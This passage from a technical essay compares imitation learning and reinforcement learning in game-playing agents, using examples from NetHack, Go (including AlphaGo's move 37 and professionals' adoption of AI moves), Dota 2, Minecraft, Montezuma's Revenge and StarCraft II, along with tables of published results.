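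Better cloning also raised the score without RL. Tuyls and colleagues later trained a clone that scored 7,784, a gain about half as large as the one from RL with kickstarting. It learned from at most 55 billion steps, fewer than the earlier clone, but it used a transformer and could see the character's inventory. AutoAscend relies on the inventory and on a long record of past events. In separate tests, clones predicted AutoAscend's actions better when they could see the inventory and when they could look back as far as 4,096 steps.

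Missing information may also help explain how RL improved the older clone. If AutoAscend chooses an action because of an item the clone can't see, the clone can only learn how often AutoAscend takes that action in situations that look the same to it. RL can favor actions that work well still without that information. Nobody has tested how much of the gain came from this.

### Why 1,551 and 10,588 are not comparable

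The kickstarted agent's score of 10,588 isn't directly comparable with the 1,551 scored by Piterbarg and colleagues' best agent, because the first is for the human monk alone and the second is an average over all 13 roles. The sevenfold difference therefore doesn't show how much kickstarting improved RL. Monks are strong early in the game because they fight well without weapons, and AutoAscend's score doubles from 8,556 across all roles to 17,274 as a human monk. Tuyls and colleagues report that a transformer clone by Piterbarg and colleagues scored 1,974 as a human monk, while Piterbarg and colleagues' two designs averaged 1,318 and 1,151 across all roles.

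The two agents reached 18% and 61% of AutoAscend's score. Most of that difference existed before RL, because Wołczyk and colleagues started with a much stronger clone. RL multiplied the clone's score by 1.7 in one case and by 2.0 in the other.

The score is also a poor measure of progress toward winning. Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* that an agent can keep raising it by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters as they appear. Expert players can win while deliberately keeping their score low, according to *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026).

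Wołczyk and colleagues defend the score as a reasonable proxy because the kickstarted agent also collected the most gold, explored the most and went deepest. This supports their ranking of the methods, but an agent that doubles its score isn't necessarily twice as close to winning. The kickstarted agent's games ended on dungeon level 2.66 on average. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, a 2026 review, concludes that no approach had made significant progress toward completing the game.

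### Thirty billion steps without demonstrations

An agent can learn to score more than the 776 points that RL earned from random weights, even without demonstrations. In *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments*, Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way for 30 billion steps, which took about two weeks on one GPU. Their network has two modes of play, one rewarded for points and the other for regaining health. A controller, also rewarded for points, decides which mode to use and for how long.

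The controller chose the health mode 96% of the time while the character was at the lowest experience level. In this mode the agent fought monsters that attacked it but didn't look for others, so it stayed near the top of the dungeon until it was stronger, as good human players do. The agent outscored ordinary RL agents that had trained for just as long, and its score was still rising when training ended.

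The same was true for the ranger and the archaeologist, although both scored far less than the monk. Henaff and colleagues plot these scores without tabulating them, and their agents choose from a reduced set of actions, so a direct comparison with the kickstarted agent would be unreliable.

Even 30 billion steps may be far too few to match the average human score of about 127,000. Extrapolating from much smaller runs, Tuyls and colleagues estimated that an ordinary RL agent would need 0.93 trillion steps to reach that score with a network of 67 billion parameters, or 13.2 trillion steps with one of 4.4 billion. These estimates are only a rough guide because they differ by a factor of 14 and, more importantly, the largest network in those runs had just 50 million parameters.

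Changing the reward may help more than extra training. Matthews and colleagues rewarded their agents for revealing new parts of the map and trained them for 40 billion steps, also without demonstrations. An ordinary RL agent learned to keep descending without turning back, so in more than half of its games it missed the Gnomish Mines, a side branch that starts on one of levels 2 to 4. Their best agent used a controller that could mix several rewards, including one for going back up. It often visited both the Mines and the Oracle, a landmark between levels 5 and 9. The kickstarted agent usually didn't get that deep, but the two experiments used different rewards and amounts of training, so we can't tell from them whether starting from a clone would also help an agent rewarded for exploring.

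## Why some games needed human demonstrations and others did not

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo, started from random play and became stronger than every earlier version of AlphaGo. In NetHack, and in Minecraft played with a mouse and keyboard, agents that started from random weights made almost no progress. The main reason for the difference is how often an untrained agent earns a reward. Other factors are how many rewards the agent can earn on the way to the goal, whether self-play supplies opponents of similar strength, whether search can find better moves than the current policy, and how many actions the agent can choose from.

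### The chance of a first reward

RL can only reinforce behavior that has earned a reward at least once. To collect a log in Minecraft, a player who is already facing a tree has to attack it 60 times in a row, which takes three seconds. Baker and colleagues point out that a policy that attacks or doesn't at the flip of a coin succeeds with a probability of

(1/2)⁶⁰ ≈ 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁹

or about 10⁻¹⁸. At 20 actions per second, such a policy would need an average of 3.7 billion years in front of the tree to get one log. VPT's RL run from random weights had only about 25 years of play and never learned to collect logs reliably.

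The chance of success rises steeply as the policy improves. A policy that attacks 90% of the time succeeds in about one in 560 attempts (0.9⁶⁰), and one that attacks 99% of the time succeeds in 55% of attempts. A clone that plays poorly can therefore still be useful if it attacks trees persistently enough to give RL some successes to reinforce.

Every finished game of Go has a winner, even if both sides move at random, so AlphaGo Zero's first training games contain as many wins as losses. Its training games end when both players pass, when one resigns or after 722 moves, and the program can score any final position.

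In self-play, an agent wins about half its games even as it improves, because its opponent is a copy of itself. A beginner playing a fixed opponent rated 2,000 Elo points higher would win about one game in 100,000 and learn almost nothing from the rest. Minecraft and NetHack have no opponent that starts out weak and improves along with the agent.

Self-play in a game with a winner isn't always enough for an agent to learn without human demonstrations. In a small DeepMind experiment, AlphaStar barely learned to play without human data. A StarCraft II game ends only when one side has lost every building, and two random players will presumably almost never get that far.

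### AlphaGo Zero against a network trained on human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) compared AlphaGo Zero with a network of the same design that learned from human games on KGS, the server that also supplied the data for AlphaGo's imitation network. Each network trained for three days, and a larger AlphaGo Zero network later trained for 40 days. The table shows how well the networks predicted moves and results in a separate set of professional games.

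| Network | Moves predicted | Error in predicting the result |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network trained on human games was best at predicting professionals' moves. On new KGS games, its accuracy was 60.4%, compared with 57.0% for AlphaGo's clone. It was also the stronger player at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. The paper's table clearly shows that AlphaGo Zero was also better at predicting who would win, although the text states the opposite.

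AlphaGo Zero was trained without human games, but it chose the professional's move in about half of the positions. Self-play seems to have led it to many of the moves that people prefer.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. This result is weak evidence that human data held AlphaGo back, because AlphaGo Lee used an older network design. When Silver and colleagues trained both designs on the same self-play games, the newer one was about 1,200 Elo points stronger.

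The comparison with the human-trained network is much fairer, but it compares RL alone with imitation alone. Testing whether demonstrations help RL would require running the same RL from a human-trained network and from a random one. The closest example is AlphaGo Master, which used the same network design, search and RL method as AlphaGo Zero but started from a clone of human play. In a 100-game match, the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero won 89 games and Master won 11. Master also used hand-designed inputs and an older way of evaluating positions, so its human start may not be what made it weaker. Still, the match provides no evidence that starting from human games leads to a stronger program in the end.

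AlphaGo Zero shows that RL can create skill without an imitation stage. It started with a random policy, which wouldn't beat a professional in any realistic number of attempts, so nearly all the skill it learned was new. We can't infer from this how much RL adds to a policy that already imitates humans well, especially when a KL penalty keeps the new policy close to the imitation policy.

### How search takes the place of human players

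AlphaGo Zero learns by imitation as well, but it imitates its own search. In each position of a self-play game, the program runs 1,600 simulations, guided by a network that outputs move probabilities p and a predicted result v. It then turns the number of simulations spent on each move into a second set of probabilities, π, and picks its move from those. Training lowers

(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ

where z is the result of the game. (The full version also includes a small penalty on large weights.) The second term is the behavior-cloning loss, with the search in the role of the demonstrator. Silver and colleagues trained the human-data network with the same formula, except that π was 1 for the move the person played and 0 for all others, and the first term had less weight.

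If the network gives a move a 10% probability but the search spends 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on it because the resulting positions look good, training pushes the network's probability toward 75%. The improved network then guides a stronger search, as in the Hex experiments, whereas human demonstrations do not improve during training.

This training can start without human demonstrations because the rules determine who has won a finished game. The network first learns to evaluate positions near the end of the game. Search can then find better moves from slightly earlier positions, and the process repeats back toward the opening. The program also mixes random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%, so that it sometimes tries moves to which the network gives a low probability.

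After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search. With five seconds of search per move, the rating was 5,185, so the search was still far stronger than the network trained to imitate it.

Search works well in Go because the program knows the rules exactly, both players see the whole board, and each turn has at most 362 options, including passing. In StarCraft II, players can't see most of the map, and there are far too many possible actions for a search to try more than a tiny sample.

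### OpenAI Five had no demonstrations but a detailed reward

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 decisions per hero, and each team sees only part of the map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which was trained without demonstrations. It played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against older ones. In April 2019, after ten months of training, it beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although these wins include 3,140 games that the human side abandoned.

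A win can be rewarded only once per game, so OpenAI Five also earned rewards for gold, experience, kills and damage to enemy buildings, and lost points when its heroes died. Early in a game, collecting about 830 gold earned a hero as much reward as a win. The team chose these rewards based on its knowledge of what good players do.

The agent also played a restricted game, with only 17 of the 117 heroes and none of the items that let a player control several units at once. The developers wrote fixed rules for which items to buy, which abilities to improve and how to use the courier that delivers items. When they let the agent make such decisions itself, it sometimes stopped using a new action before it had found the few situations in which the action helps. The developers used data from human games only to choose items, and they varied those choices at random during training to prepare the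 agent for unfamiliar opponents.

The detailed reward was helpful but not essential for learning the basics. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded an agent based only on whether it won or lost. It learned much more slowly but reached a rating of 155. On the same scale, random play is rated 0, a scripted bot that can beat beginners about 105, and the version that beat OG 254. A lead of 8.3 points means a win rate of about 80%, so the agent would almost always beat the bot and lose to the version that beat OG. Nobody knows whether it would have caught up with more training.

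OpenAI Five reached the top level of a very complex game without demonstrations, but it had considerable human help in other forms. Berner and colleagues did not train a version that started from human games, so their results can't show how much time demonstrations would have saved.

### Dreamer 3's diamonds came with easier controls

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* reports that Dreamer 3 was the first agent to find diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a hand-designed series of easier tasks. In all ten training runs, it found at least one within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play. Each run took nine days on a single GPU.

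Dreamer 3's version of Minecraft was much easier to learn than VPT's. The agent could craft an item with a single action instead of dragging materials around a menu. The developers also changed how blocks break, which removes the obstacle in the log calculation, that an agent choosing actions at random can rarely keep a key pressed for long. At each step, Dreamer 3 picked one action from a list. Dreamer 4, which uses a mouse and keyboard, chooses among 121 mouse movements and any combination of 23 keys, according to Hafner and colleagues. That makes about a billion combinations. Dreamer 3 also received exact counts of the items it was carrying, which VPT's agent had to read off the screen.

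The agent earned 1 point the first time it obtained each of 12 items, from the log to the diamond. VPT's agents also earned rewards for items along the way, so the reward probably doesn't explain the difference.

Other agents' results in the same environment show how much the controls mattered. PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, averaged 5.1 points, or about the first five items, up to a wooden pickaxe. VPT's agent couldn't learn to collect logs when trained from random initialization. Dreamer 3 averaged 9.1 points, so its world model evidently helped a lot, but even PPO got past the first steps with the easier controls.

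At the end of training, Dreamer 3 found diamonds in 0.4% of its episodes, which lasted up to 30 minutes. VPT's best agent, which started from a model trained to imitate human players, found them in almost 20% of ten-minute episodes with the harder controls. However, that agent's RL stage used about 140 times as many steps as Dreamer 3, which was still improving when its training ended. It is therefore unclear from these results how much of the difference comes from demonstrations.

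### Montezuma's Revenge with and without a demonstration

In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about exploring a temple, the first reward is for a key in the first room. To reach it, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb up a third ladder. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) reports that random play earns a reward about once every half a million steps.

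A toy problem shows why random exploration is slow when the only reward is far away. An agent walks along a cliff, and at each of N steps, one of two actions takes it forward and the other makes it fall and start over. The only reward is at the end. A random agent needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to reach it, so each step added to the walk doubles the time.

A demonstration can reduce the exploration needed for a walk of N steps from 2ᴺ to roughly N². The agent first starts one step from the end, where it quickly finds the reward. Once it has learned that step, it starts two steps from the end, then three, until it can complete the whole walk. Collecting a log by coin flips is like walking a cliff of 60 steps, for which 2ᴺ is about 10¹⁸ and N² is 3,600.

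Salimans and Chen used the same method in Montezuma's Revenge. They recorded one 15-minute game that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes. The agent started near the end of this recording, and they moved its starting point back whenever at least 20% of its attempts did about as well as the demonstration. The demonstration only determined where the agent practiced, and the agent never learned to predict the recorded actions. After two weeks of training on 128 GPUs, it scored 74,500 from the beginning of the game.

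Among agents that used no demonstrations, the two best scores Salimans and Chen list are 3,706 and 6,600. Both agents earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Three agents that learned from demonstrations in other ways scored 4,740, 29,384 and 41,098. Dreamer 3, a later agent without demonstrations, scored only 1,852.

The score of 74,500 makes the agent look more skilled than it was, because the game is deterministic and an agent can do well by memorizing a route. When Salimans and Chen made the agent repeat its previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell to 10,000. The method also worked much worse in two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall.

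Other exploration methods did far better without human demonstrations. Go-Explore, announced in 2018, saves promising situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. Like Salimans and Chen's agent, it can try something new without repeating the whole route, but it finds the starting points itself. With some hand-coded information about the game, it scored far more than 74,500 points.

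The number of available actions matters less in determining whether an agent needs demonstrations than how many specific choices it has to get right before its next reward. Montezuma's Revenge is hard even though an Atari joystick allows only 18 inputs. OpenAI Five learned without demonstrations, although it had between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from at an average step, depending on the hero.

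### Do demonstrations only save time?

An agent without demonstrations will eventually find any reward that is possible to get, as long as its policy gives every action some probability. But if that would take billions of years, the agent will never learn the task in practice. It is more useful to ask whether agents without demonstrations have caught up with agents that had them.

| Game | Without demonstrations | With demonstrations | Caught up? |
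|---|---|---|---|
| Go | AlphaGo Zero: 5,185 Elo | AlphaGo Master: 4,858 Elo | Yes |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five beat the world champions | Not tested | Unknown |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Go-Explore: far more than 74,500 points | 74,500 points | Yes |
| Minecraft | Diamonds in 0.4% of episodes, with easier controls | Diamonds in almost 20% of episodes | No |
| NetHack, human monk | 776 points | 10,588 points | No |
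| StarCraft II, small experiment | 149 Elo | 1,540 Elo | No |

Results in Go support the claim that demonstrations only save time. They saved little, since the network trained on human games kept its lead for less than a day. In Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore also caught up with agents that learned from demonstrations, but it used hand-coded information about the game.

In Minecraft, NetHack and StarCraft II, nobody has shown that agents trained without demonstrations can catch up with those trained with them. In 2025, Hafner and colleagues still described VPT as the strongest Minecraft agent in the literature that uses a mouse and keyboard. But the agents without demonstrations in these games trained for much less time than the largest RL runs, so the results don't rule out that they could catch up.

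More training alone is unlikely to be enough when the first reward depends on a long, exact sequence of actions. If the chance of success is 10⁻¹⁸, an agent trained a thousand times longer will still almost certainly never succeed. Developers have made more progress by changing the task, simplifying the controls in Minecraft and adding extra rewards in Dota 2. Both changes rely on people who know how to play, so they replace demonstrations with another kind of human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero needed much less human knowledge because the rules of Go determine a winner for every game and make it possible to search for better moves.

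## New Go moves and what human professionals took from them

AlphaGo's developers reported how likely a person would have been to choose its most famous move, so that move can be compared directly with human play. Go and chess professionals have also studied moves that programs found through self-play, and the professionals' later games give some evidence of whether those moves were new and good.

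### Move 37 against Lee Sedol

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, four games to one in a match in Seoul. AlphaGo played Black in the second game, and its move 37 was a *shoulder hit* on the fifth line from the edge of the board.

A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side nearer the center. It presses the opponent's stone toward the edge, where the opponent usually gets territory, while the player who made the hit gets influence over the center. Players normally do this to stones on the third line. Lee's stone was on the fourth line, so he stood to gain an extra row of territory, which most players would have considered too much to concede.

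Lee took more than 12 minutes to answer, as Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*. Lee later said the move had changed his mind about AlphaGo, which he had thought merely calculated probabilities.

The move did not win the game by itself. Regan (2016), in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, cites an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterward. Lee lost after running short of time. Better evidence that the move was good comes from KataGo, a later open-source program stronger than any human. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have made one other exchange first and then played the same move.

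### Where the 1-in-10,000 estimate came from

Almost all the professional commentators agreed that no human would have chosen move 37. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, checked the program and reported that it had estimated the probability of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, according to Coconote's transcript of the documentary *AlphaGo*. Google gave the same figure in a post after the match.

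The 1-in-10,000 estimate almost certainly came from the policy network trained on human games, because that is the part of AlphaGo built to predict a person's move. Silver also describes the move as going beyond the program's "human guide". The estimate therefore describes only the policy network's prediction before any search, not AlphaGo's own chance of playing the move.

A player choosing at random among the roughly 325 empty points would have played the move about 30 times as often as this estimate implies. The network had evidently learned from human games that this kind of move is bad. The exact figure is less certain, since even millions of recorded positions contain few examples of moves this rare.

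Google reports the same estimate, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only game he won. A human can therefore find a move by thinking about the position even when an imitation network assigns it an extremely low probability.

### How AlphaGo came to play the move

Search can choose a move other than the one the imitation network rates most likely. It scores each move by adding its average result so far to a bonus proportional to the network's probability for that move, then follows the move with the highest score. If every move had the same average result, the search would try each one in proportion to its probability. It would then first try a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 after about 10,000 simulations.

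Ten thousand simulations is not many. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 in about 0.4 seconds, so 10,000 would take it about 2.5 seconds. The version that played Lee Sedol used different hardware and a different search, but it had two hours for the game.

Once the search has tried a move, the results matter far more than the original probability. Suppose a rival move has a probability of 50%, and the search has divided 100,000 simulations equally between it and move 37. With the constant from the 2016 AlphaGo paper, the rival's bonus is

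5 × 0.5 × √100,000 / 50,001 ≈ 0.016

and the bonus for move 37 is practically zero. Move 37 can keep up if its average result is 0.016 higher on a scale from −1 to +1, which is less than one percentage point of winning probability. AlphaGo plays the move with the most simulations, so even a slight advantage can be enough if the search has time to confirm it.

Silver and colleagues had AlphaGo score the end of each simulated line by averaging the value network's estimate with the outcome of a quick playout to the end of the game. Move 37 must have done well on this combined measure, but neither they nor Google report the individual evaluations. It is therefore unclear whether the value network favored the move immediately or only after the search had looked many moves ahead.

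RL contributed to move 37 through the value network. AlphaGo's search didn't use the policy network fine-tuned by self-play, so the move isn't evidence that this network would have played it. According to Silver and colleagues in the AlphaGo Zero paper, the team trained the value network of the version that beat Lee on the results of fast games that the full program, including search, played against itself, and repeated this several times. The evaluation that favored move 37 thus came from both RL and search.

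AlphaGo probably failed to anticipate move 78 because its search explored such an improbable move too little, although Google doesn't give an explanation. To prepare for the move, AlphaGo would have had to consider it as a reply several turns ahead. Only some of the simulations reach any one position that deep in the tree, so the search may never try a reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

Both sides of the dispute over whether reinforcement learning sharpens existing skills or adds new ones can cite move 37. The imitation network gave the move a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so 10,000 samples from the network would include it at least once about 63% of the time. The rest of AlphaGo therefore only had to select a move that the network could already produce. But the network ranked the move among the worst on the board, and recognizing that it was good required knowledge that the network's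 probabilities didn't reflect and the commentators didn't have. If a game needed two such moves, the network would play both about once in 100 million attempts.

Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that training involves several sources of randomness, so a second AlphaGo trained on the same human games wouldn't necessarily play move 37. However, KataGo's analysis suggests that the move was more than an accident of one training run.

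### Openings AlphaGo Zero found without human games

AlphaGo Zero's openings provide broader evidence, because it played 4.9 million training games in three days, starting from random moves. Go players use standard corner sequences, called *joseki*, that are supposed to give both sides a fair result. Silver and colleagues recorded when AlphaGo Zero first played some of these sequences and which ones it favored at different times.

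AlphaGo Zero rediscovered five joseki (corner sequences) that are common in professional play, including the small avalanche, a complicated fight in which both players push along the side, and the much simpler "attach and draw back". It also learned the main ideas of Go, but not in the order people learn them. Ladders, a way of capturing stones by chasing them across the board, are among the first things a beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

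| Hours of training | What AlphaGo Zero played |
|---|---|
| 3 | Tried greedily to capture stones, like a beginner |
| 10 | Favored a weak corner move |
| 19 | Showed the basics of territory, influence and keeping groups alive |
| 47 | Played the 3-3 invasion more than any other corner sequence |
| 70 | Played balanced games with several fights at once |

The *3-3 invasion* is a move on the third line from both edges of a corner, usually underneath an opponent's stone on the 4-4 point. The invader takes the corner, and the opponent gets a wall facing the center. Humans already played the move before AlphaGo Zero, and Silver and colleagues note that the joseki (standard corner sequence) the program favored 47 hours into training was also common among professionals. But conventional teaching discouraged invading very early in the game, when the opponent's wall can still influence most of the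 board.

AlphaGo Zero later dropped this version of the joseki in favor of a new variation. The paper describes the joseki variants that AlphaGo Zero ultimately preferred as previously unknown. Self-play thus reproduced human knowledge of corner play, then replaced part of it. This is stronger evidence of a new skill than move 37, since AlphaGo Zero was not refining moves learned from humans and came to play the new variation regularly.

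### Professional Go after 2016

Professionals began to use the programs' ideas soon after the match. Google DeepMind (2017) quotes the world champion Zhou Ruiyang, who said AlphaGo had made players feel freer and that "no move is impossible to play anymore".

The largest study of what happened next is *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023). The researchers analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move by how much lower the chance of winning was than if the player had made the move a superhuman Go program preferred, with a smaller difference meaning a better decision. They simulated 58 billion game patterns to do this, or about 10,000 per move.

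They also measured novelty by checking whether anyone had made the same decision in an earlier game. Nearly every game of Go eventually becomes unique, so the useful measure is how soon players leave known sequences.

Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. According to Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*, decision quality had stayed fairly level for 66 years before it began to rise in 2016 and 2017. Novel moves also became more frequent and appeared earlier in the game. They had been worse than familiar moves on average before the programs appeared, but were better afterward.

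The timing fits the idea that players learned from AI, but the study has no comparison group of professionals who didn't use it. A player who memorizes a program's opening will score well even without understanding it, because a similar program grades the moves. With 5.8 million moves, even a small improvement can be statistically significant.

Copying can raise the novelty measure too, because an AI move counts as new the first time a professional plays it. After that it is in the records and no longer counts, so a few popular AI openings can't keep novelty high for long. Scientific American reports that the researchers concluded memorization couldn't fully account for the better decisions and was unlikely to explain the increase in novelty. Some of the change therefore probably reflects players' own exploration. Shin emphasizes this in *Unleashing human potential*, describing AI as a catalyst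 for human innovation.

Players could learn more than isolated moves partly because they gained access to the programs themselves. A discussion on the essayist Henrik Karlsson's website includes the argument that players learn little from a single AI move, because a small change elsewhere on the board can make a different move best. A player who can also see the sequences of moves the program predicts will come next has a much better chance of working out when the move applies.

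### Assessments ten years after the match

Reports from 2026 put more emphasis on copying. AI Productivity's *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves*, a summary of a feature in MIT Technology Review, describes players who try to copy the programs' moves as closely as possible and says openings have converged across the profession. Lee says copying moves from an answer key is no longer art, in a passage of the feature that towforce quoted on a computer chess forum in reply to smatovic (2026).

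This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that novelty increased. Shin and colleagues compared each game with earlier ones, and their data end in 2021. If professionals all switch to the same new opening, their games can become more alike while differing more from earlier games. Professionals can also play the same first moves and then leave known sequences sooner than before.

Players' agreement with AI is far from complete. Yangcheng Evening News's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a Chinese report on a match between a human and KataGo, gives an agreement rate of 37.5% for Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, and an average of 28.5%. The method behind these figures must be stricter than counting how often a player makes a program's first choice, because AlphaGo Zero's network matched professionals' moves in about half of the positions in its tests without learning from their games.

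Shin Jin-seo trains with AI for more than ten hours a day, but KataGo still surprised him in July 2026, ten years after move 37. He started the first game of the match with a two-stone advantage and lost. He said the third move was completely unexpected and made all his preparation useless.

Ordinary methods can produce such moves. Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, wrote in November 2026 that AlphaGo consisted of fairly standard parts. She mostly agrees with a DeepMind engineer in the documentary who calls it "a very, very simple program".

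### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to chess grandmasters

Studies of tournament play can't separate what professionals learned from what they copied. A small chess experiment tested learning more directly by measuring whether grandmasters could apply a program's ideas in positions they hadn't seen. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment, which used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess from self-play much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. A later version appeared in PNAS in 2025.

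The researchers looked for concepts in the network's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each position. They compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. If z⁺ is the network's activity in a position from a preferred line and z⁻ is its activity in the corresponding position from a rejected line, a concept is a list of weights v for which

v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

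holds along the lines. Many lists of weights could satisfy this, so the method uses convex optimization to find one that depends on as little of the network's activity as possible. The result is a direction in the network's activity, with no name or verbal explanation attached.

Most directions found this way are of no use to a human player, so the team applied two filters. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, then checking whether that version chose better moves in other positions involving the concept. They tested for novelty by comparing how well patterns from AlphaZero's games and patterns from human games accounted for the concept, and kept concepts that AlphaZero's games explained better.

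Four top grandmasters then solved positions illustrating the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, and solved new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

The results suggest that AlphaZero had learned ideas that elite players didn't already use but could pick up from examples. They don't show how much the players learned from the examples, because the study had only four grandmasters and no untaught group for comparison. Some of the improvement could have come from practice with unusual positions. Answers were also scored against AlphaZero's own moves, so a grandmaster could have improved by getting better at guessing what the program would choose. The study didn't test whether the players won more games afterward.

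In the teachability test, the student network learned by copying the stronger network's choices, without playing new games of its own. Once RL and search have found an idea, imitation can pass it on to another network and apparently to people. Even before any RL, a clone trained on professional games from the 2020s would therefore play some moves that AlphaGo's clone would almost never have played.

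### Adoption as evidence

A move was new to human practice if professionals rarely played it in decades of recorded games and then adopted it after seeing a program use it. Their continued use of the move is evidence that it is good. Professionals play for prize money against opponents who study the same programs, so a bad opening would soon lose them games. They may first try a move because it is fashionable or because they respect AI, but those reasons are less likely to explain why professionals still play it after years of attempts to refute it.

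Programs such as KataGo learned from self-play with search, as AlphaGo Zero did, so they could make the same mistakes. When KataGo rates a move that AlphaGo played highly, that isn't fully independent evidence that the move is good.

Professionals' adoption of a move also can't show which part of the training discovered it. AlphaGo Zero learned by copying its own search, so its new joseki are evidence of what RL and search can find together, and we can't infer that RL alone would have found them. In AlphaGo, a search guided by the imitation network might have found some of the new moves using playouts, without a value network trained on self-play.

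Researchers could directly test whether RL or search produced move 37 by giving the position before it to AlphaGo's imitation network, to the same network after RL, and to a program that combines the imitation network with search but uses no RL. If only the network trained with RL often played the move, RL would explain it, and if only the program with search did, search would. As another test, researchers could check whether the network from the 2026 self-play method for Go that trains without search also learns to invade early at the 3-3 point.

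## What else differs between the agents being compared

The gap between a clone and its RL-trained successor includes the effect of every other difference between the two agents. The RL agent usually gets more computation, experience and tuning, so most of these differences make RL's contribution look larger than it is, though a few make it look smaller.

### Which clone the RL agent is compared with

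In 2023, Mathieu and colleagues rated three versions of AlphaStar's clone on the same scale as the final agent.

| Version of the clone | Elo | Final agent's lead |
|---|---|---|
| One network for all three races | 1,171 | 1,797 |
| A separate network for each race | 1,280 | 1,688 |
| The same, fine-tuned on top players' wins | 1,545 | 1,423 |

RL seems to add about 1,800 points when the baseline is the weakest clone and about 1,420 when it is the strongest. The final agent also had a separate network for each race and started from the fine-tuned clone, so 1,420 is the better estimate. Of the 374 points between the weakest and strongest clones, separate networks account for 109 and fine-tuning for 265. Any error in the final agent's rating would shift its gap to each of the three clones by the same amount.

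Imitation could produce a stronger agent than even the best of these clones. The team's new all-race clone is rated 1,380, or 209 points above the old one, mainly because of better tuning. If separate networks and fine-tuning helped the new clone as much as the old one, it would reach about 1,750, and AlphaStar's lead would shrink to about 1,210. That probably overestimates the new clone, because fine-tuning added only 105 points to it, compared with 265 for the old one. The gain may have been smaller because the new clone could already aim for top-level play by using the player's rating as an input. With the smaller gain, AlphaStar's lead would be about 1,370. RL might also have reached a higher level if it had started from the better clone.

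The choice of demonstrations matters about as much. As described earlier, a clone of only the top players' games won 65% of its games against the "very hard" bot, which puts it 108 Elo points above the bot. A clone of everyone above 3,500 MMR that was then fine-tuned on top players' wins won 89%, which puts it 363 points above. A study that used the first clone as its imitation baseline would wrongly credit RL with the 255-point difference.

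The top players' games make up about 2.3% of the episodes. In another test, a clone trained on 10% of the episodes did almost as well as one trained on all of them, but clones trained on much smaller sets overfit.

### Computation and experience

AlphaStar's final agent used several orders of magnitude more computing power than the agents that Mathieu and colleagues trained on recordings. According to Vinyals and colleagues, each agent in the league processed about 50,000 steps per second. Over 44 days of training, that comes to about 190 billion steps per agent, or 2.3 trillion for all 12. Mathieu and colleagues' new clone trained on 10 billion steps.

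Nobody has published a StarCraft II clone trained with as much compute as the league, so we can only guess how good one would be. Mathieu and colleagues' standard clone, which has no memory, stopped improving after about 10 billion observations. A version with a transformer as its memory kept improving. Its win rate rose from 85% after 10 billion observations to 89% after 20 billion, a gain of about 62 Elo points.

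If every further doubling of training added as much, a thousand times more training would add about 620 points, less than half of AlphaStar's 1,420-point lead. Closing the gap would take 23 doublings, or about eight million times as much training. The gains would almost certainly shrink much sooner, because the dataset has only 3.5 billion observations and longer training just repeats them. This extrapolation is based on a single pair of training runs, but it suggests that computation alone explains well under half of the gap.

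The league's extra training steps also used new games, which cloning never provides, however long it runs. As with DAgger, practice on new games may have helped independently of any reward.

### How cloning improves with scale

For NetHack, Tuyls and colleagues measured how much a clone gains from more computation. They trained networks of ten sizes, from 200,000 to 200 million parameters, and found the best average score R for each amount of computation C. The results roughly followed

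R = 1 / (a · C^γ + b)

where a, b and γ are fitted constants and γ is negative. As C grows, the first term in the denominator shrinks toward zero and the score levels off at 1/b.

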